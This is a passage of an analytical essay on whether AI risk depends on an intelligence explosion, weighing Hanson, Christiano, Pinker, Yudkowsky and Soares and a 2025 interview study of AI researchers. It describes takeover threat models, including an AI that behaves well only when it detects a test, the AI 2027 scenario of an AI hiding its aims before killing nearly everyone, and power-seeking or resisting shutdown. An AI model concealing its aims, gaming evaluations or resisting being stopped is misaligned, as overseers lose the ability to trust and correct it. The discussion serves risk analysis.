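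AI could also *become too capable for people to check its work*. This doesn't require self-improvement, fast or slow, because gradual progress by other means would have the same result. But automation makes the problem more pressing. A company whose staff can't read code as quickly as AI writes it has to wait or check less, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to check less. One employee at Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Some work is easy to check however hard it was to produce. For example, a computer can verify a proof that no person could have found. It is much harder to verify that a model behaves well because it has good aims and not because it has detected a test.

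Finally, *each generation of AI may shape the next*. An AI that writes its successor's training examples, designs the tests and grades the answers could pass on its faults without anyone noticing. Suppose every handover has a 99% chance of preserving the aims that people intended. If nobody ever repairs the damage, the chance that those aims survive is about 90% after ten generations and about 37% after a hundred. If people compare each generation with the same independent standard, the errors need not build up, just as Whitworth's three plates removed errors that a lathe would have copied.

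The risk that AI systems will pass flawed aims on to their successors depends much more on how completely AI controls the process than on how fast it runs. The loop can be slow, but AI has to control enough of it that no independent check remains. At six months a generation, a hundred generations would take fifty years, which is a long time for the process to go unchecked. This is probably also where AI differs most from earlier technologies, because lathes used to make other lathes passed on their errors but had no aims to pass on.

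### Does the danger require an explosion?

Hanson thinks the case mostly does depend on self-improvement. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, August 2017), he compares AI systems with organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet none has destroyed the world. Their owners try to keep control of them because losing it is expensive. Everyone else relies on law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain organisations, without needing to approve each action or understand their motives. Hanson asks why the same methods would not work for AI, and why people should not wait to deal with most problems until they appear.

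He made an exception for foom, since laws and competitors can't restrain a system more powerful than the rest of the world put together. But he thought foom much less likely than Yudkowsky did, because it would require one small team's AI to become, within hours to months, better at stealing resources or at innovating than everyone else combined, including all the other AIs.

The comparison with organisations is weak in one respect, because organisations consist of people. A general who plans a coup needs soldiers who will obey, and a company that breaks the law has employees who might report it. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI might have no such check.

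Hanson also did not promise that people would stay in charge. He wrote that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and that preventing this seemed to him "very hard, and not obviously worth solving". His disagreement with the people he criticised is therefore partly about values. Anyone who thinks that permanently losing the future to machines with very different aims would be a catastrophe has a reason to worry even if it happens slowly.

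Thorstad doubts that research could keep yielding enough progress to sustain an intelligence explosion, and he thinks the case for existential risk is much weaker without one. El Louadi similarly argues that *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both rest on one chain of claims, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, meaning an AI whose aims fatally conflict with ours. He counts sixty years without an explosion as evidence against the whole chain. But nobody expected an explosion before AI could do AI research, so most of those years are very weak evidence.

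The book also depends less on an explosion than El Louadi suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current methods, it will kill us. This could be true whether the AI came from a runaway loop or from companies training larger and larger models, so showing that there will be no explosion would not refute the book. An explosion would, however, bring the danger sooner and leave less time to prevent it.

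Christiano is a clearer example, because he expects a gradual speed-up. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson's 2017 post, notes that Christiano doesn't think foom is very likely but still considers work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the aims we intend, urgent. It also suggests that the warning signs that would justify this work may already have appeared. Hanson linked the fear to foom again in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), and a commenter objected that many people were also worried about slow scenarios.

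One such scenario does not require a sudden disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people might hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems until they had permanently lost their influence over the future. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of replacing the systems or changing the arrangement.

Automating AI research could also be dangerous without reaching full self-improvement. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does much of the work of developing AI, but people still set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same systems could help a government watch its whole population or help propagandists manipulate each person individually.

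The gains might be uneven, however. Self-improvement could make AI much better at writing efficient training code but only slightly better at running a government. Many organisations may also take years to adopt new systems, which is a good reason to expect gradual effects on hospitals, courts and most businesses. It is a weaker reason to expect slow AI research, because a company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

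### Aims and control

Self-improvement would not be dangerous by itself. Suppose AI became far better than people at designing AI, but always did what its developers intended and stopped when they told it to. Faster self-improvement would then produce better assistants sooner. A catastrophe requires a threat, such as an AI with harmful aims or people who use an obedient AI to seize power, and a reason why nobody could stop it.

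Pinker is sceptical about the aims attributed to AI. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces a podcast episode with him by asking whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The usual reply is that an AI could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because having more resources and not being switched off would help with almost any long task. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen, but say it depends on the system and the limits people place on it. It doesn't follow that every capable AI would seek power or resist being stopped.

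The catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends largely on claims other than self-improvement. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the worse of that scenario's two endings. In it, the AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and in the meantime most diseases are cured and poverty ends. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, so people live alongside it for about two and a half years. They die because it has hidden its aims from them, and slower self-improvement would not necessarily have saved them.

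The claim that AI would cause extinction needs a further argument. People live all over the world in very different conditions, and Sienicki and Sienicki think anyone who predicts extinction must explain why nobody would intervene successfully and why no group would survive or adapt. They want separate evidence for each step, because evidence of serious harm is not evidence that the harm would spread everywhere and be permanent.

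According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes us out at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". That criticism is partly fair, but rough numbers can still show how the steps combine. Suppose you think there is an even chance that AI escapes people's ability to check it, an even chance that it would then have harmful aims, and an even chance that nobody would then stop it. The chance of disaster is then one in eight, before counting any other route. Doubts at every step reduce the total quickly, but you can have serious doubts about each one and still have good reason to worry.

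### What AI researchers think

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI could cause this with or without improving itself, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the risk the researchers think depends on self-improvement.

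Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked AI researchers about recursive self-improvement in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

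Yet sixteen of the 25 interviewees also expressed doubts about explosive growth, for technical reasons such as limited computing power or data, so at least eleven both named the risk and expressed such doubts. Evidently they were worried without being sure of an explosion. Eighteen interviewees thought automated research would make other AI risks worse, and seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power.

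The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. Both groups had reasons for their views that had little to do with evidence. People who believe in such automation tend to join AI companies, which have to impress investors. One interviewee said that anyone in a university who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The company researchers also had the advantage of watching recent progress from the inside, but we can't tell from 25 interviews how much that improved their judgement. The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal connections or recommendations.

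Of the twenty interviewees who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep for internal use any AI that could speed up AI research, and only a fifth thought they would release it. The public can't learn much from the failures of systems that companies keep to themselves. The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, partly because a precise threshold may miss the real danger and a vague one is hard to enforce, but almost all favoured more transparency.

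### What would answer the sceptic?

A satisfactory answer would compare how quickly people can find and fix a fault in AI systems with how much AI changes in the meantime. It would identify important work that people can no longer check, and explain why proof checkers, independent tests or other AI systems can't check it either. If it relied on faults passing from one generation of AI systems to the next, it would need examples from real systems in which the faults survived serious attempts to remove them.

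Anyone making the case for existential risk would also have to explain why an AI, or the people in charge of it, would do something terrible, and why the rest of the world could neither prevent this nor recover from it. They should also say what evidence would count against their case. For example, if AI did nearly all AI research for several generations, and outsiders with full access kept finding and fixing its faults in time, the sceptic's comparison with earlier technologies would look much stronger.

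Sceptics who want to wait for evidence should say what would count as evidence. Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, but he has to explain why an AI that could hide its aims would show any. The signs would also have to come early enough for governments and companies to act on them, which is harder to count on if progress is speeding up.
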